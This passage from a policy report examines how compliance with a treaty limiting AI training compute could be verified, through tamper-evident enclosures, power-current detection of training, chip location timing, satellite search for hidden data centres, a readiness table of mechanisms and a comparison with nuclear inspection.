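No complete FlexHEG device is publicly known. By April 2025 there was a prototype that monitored a chip's power use from outside, but a year later Ansari wrote that no one had manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attack. IBM and the company Private Machines sell small security modules with the highest rating under the FIPS standard, and no one has publicly broken them. But Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

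They estimated that a version added to existing machines could be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. Building it into the accelerators would take longer, because old chips stay useful. They estimated that the new design would displace older chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Their aim of large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks unachievable.

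### Watching from outside

Simpler evidence comes from equipment that the verifier attaches to the building or the servers. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras. Nuclear inspectors already use both, and data centres already have some of this equipment. Los Alamos researchers defeated some seals within minutes, which is a reason not to rely on seals alone. A camera pointed at a sealed cabinet makes it much riskier to open and reseal it, as long as the verifier knows the pictures are live. Neither seals nor cameras show what a running chip is calculating.

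A chip's electric current can give some indication of whether it is off or used as declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a trained model). A program learned the pattern of the declared work (idling and inference), without any examples of training, and flagged anything that looked different. This makes cheating harder, because hidden work has to look like the specific work the owner declared. Kimpson notes that earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training, were 97% to 98% accurate overall but caught as little as 43% of training hidden by an unfamiliar method.

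The new program flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training inserted between periods of inference, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. The probe senses changes in current rather than a steady flow, so adding an ordinary power meter would help with checking idle chips.

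These results are impressive, but they come from one GPU running a very small model, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an owner who had studied it and adjusted the disguise. At the same false alarm rate, 100,000 GPUs would also produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Since large training runs need many chips, a verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips trigger alarms at once.

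The recordings that define normal work are the weakest point, because the verifier has to make them on the owner's chips. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training, 90 seconds in total, to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold. The program then completely missed one kind of hidden training. False alarms did not increase, and the program still caught nearly all undisguised training, so neither check revealed the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs while they record, which brings back some of the problem they are trying to solve.

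A separate check uses network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier can later ask the owner to show that the declared work matches those hashes. The two sides do not need a processor they both trust, and the verifier does not need to keep a readable copy of the traffic. The method tests only whether the declaration is true, so someone must still decide whether the declared work was allowed.

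Inspectors can also visit. Ansari rates periodic visits as possible today, with no technical hurdle, but they take a lot of labour and provide little evidence of what happens after the inspectors leave. Visits are most useful for checking the other equipment and for following up alarms.

### Timing a signal

A rival may also want to know that chips are still in the declared building. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, can send a chip a random number and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that this limits how far away the chip can be but does not reveal its exact position. Using several landmarks narrows the area.

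An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive early, so a distant chip cannot easily appear to be nearby. But if the chip's key is copied, a different machine near the landmark could answer for it, so location checks depend on the same secret as attestation. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US policy institute IAPS, describes timing as the most promising approach, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports demonstrations on H100s.

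Supporters cite median errors of under 100 kilometres, which is usually good enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not if the chip is near a border. Accuracy depends on the number of landmarks and the quality of the local network. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and the chips would need only a firmware update. Ansari cites an estimate of several dozen landmarks and a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

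*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, is more cautious about the cost, which it calls "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends timed signals backed by physical inspections, run by a certified third party, and warns that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. It predicts that location checks will generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. This role is useful but modest, because a chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, broken or unplugged, and someone has to inspect it to find out. The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would accept inspections or a company's own statements in place of timed signals, according to Newsroom America.

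A correct location says nothing about use. A chip can be in exactly the right building and take part in a forbidden training run.

### Chips that nobody declared

All these methods work only on chips that the verifier knows about. Nobody can seal, probe or send a signal to a chip in an unknown warehouse, so undeclared chips escape both the checks that chips are off and the checks that they are used only for permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail.

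Large data centres are easy to see from space because of their cooling equipment, but smaller ones are hard to pick out. The last column below shows how long each site would need to reach 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit on training, assuming that each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What an observer sees outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
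|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They say detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 chips, but that figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if the owner worked hard enough to hide them.

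Sales records help with the rest. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Tracking new chips from the factory is more promising, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced logic chips and only three companies supply the fast memory that accelerators need. This tracking would stop the hidden stock from growing but would not find chips that are already hidden.

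### What exists and what needs years of work

Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings are one person's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready and a stronger one isn't. These are the ones most relevant to verification and stopping chips:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
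|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' usage records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspection |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, registries of chips, attestation based on existing commercial products |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, proof of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, attestation that withstands a state |
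| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments sign |

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are mainly in the lower half. Ansari estimates that they would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy, and fears that by about 2032 to 2036 chipmaking may have spread to too many countries for anyone to require them. If work had begun in April 2026, the earliest would be deployed in about 2032, at the start of that period. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the report of a workshop with hardware-security researchers, also lists tamper resistance, privacy and lead time as unsolved problems.

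Some ratings may already be out of date. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but Kimpson's experiment has since produced one, though only for a single GPU. The experiment needed a probe rather than a new chip, which suggests that outside measurements could mature faster than methods that must wait for the next generation of accelerators.

### The nuclear comparison

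Ansari argues that hardware for treaties does not have to be unbreakable. Companies and most criminal groups will give up if cheating costs more than complying. A state can open and alter almost any chip, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical, so the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves traces. Nuclear inspection works similarly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material, applies seals and cameras, takes environmental samples and sends inspectors, but it cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

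The argument is strongest for large training runs, because cheating would require thousands of altered chips and inspectors would need to find only one. If a state altered 1,000 chips out of 100,000, inspectors who examined 500 at random would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one, though they might not recognise the alteration. The argument applies less well to stolen keys, because one key might be used to sign for many machines unless the verifier notices that it is being used too often.

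The comparison is weakest on speed. Ten thousand H100s could pass the draft treaty's training limit in three days, so an inspector who came every three months might find the broken seal long after the model was finished. Evidence of tampering would have to reach the verifier quickly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each enclosure send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an inspection.

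Discovering cheating late may also be less useful than in the nuclear case. Nuclear material is radioactive, which helps inspectors detect it at borders. AI chips aren't radioactive, and a finished model is a set of files that the owner can copy and send abroad. Finding the altered chips would prove that the state had cheated, but it would not recover the model.

Tamper evidence therefore seems the right standard for chips that are supposed to be off. They hold no secrets to extract, a seal and a camera are cheap, and the owner has to restore power before doing any harm. Tamper evidence is also reasonable for verifying declared work, if alarms arrive within hours and other governments are willing to act on them. It offers little protection against a state that breaks the seals openly, and a state that wants to keep the option of leaving an agreement has a strong reason to refuse an enclosure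 that would disable its chips.
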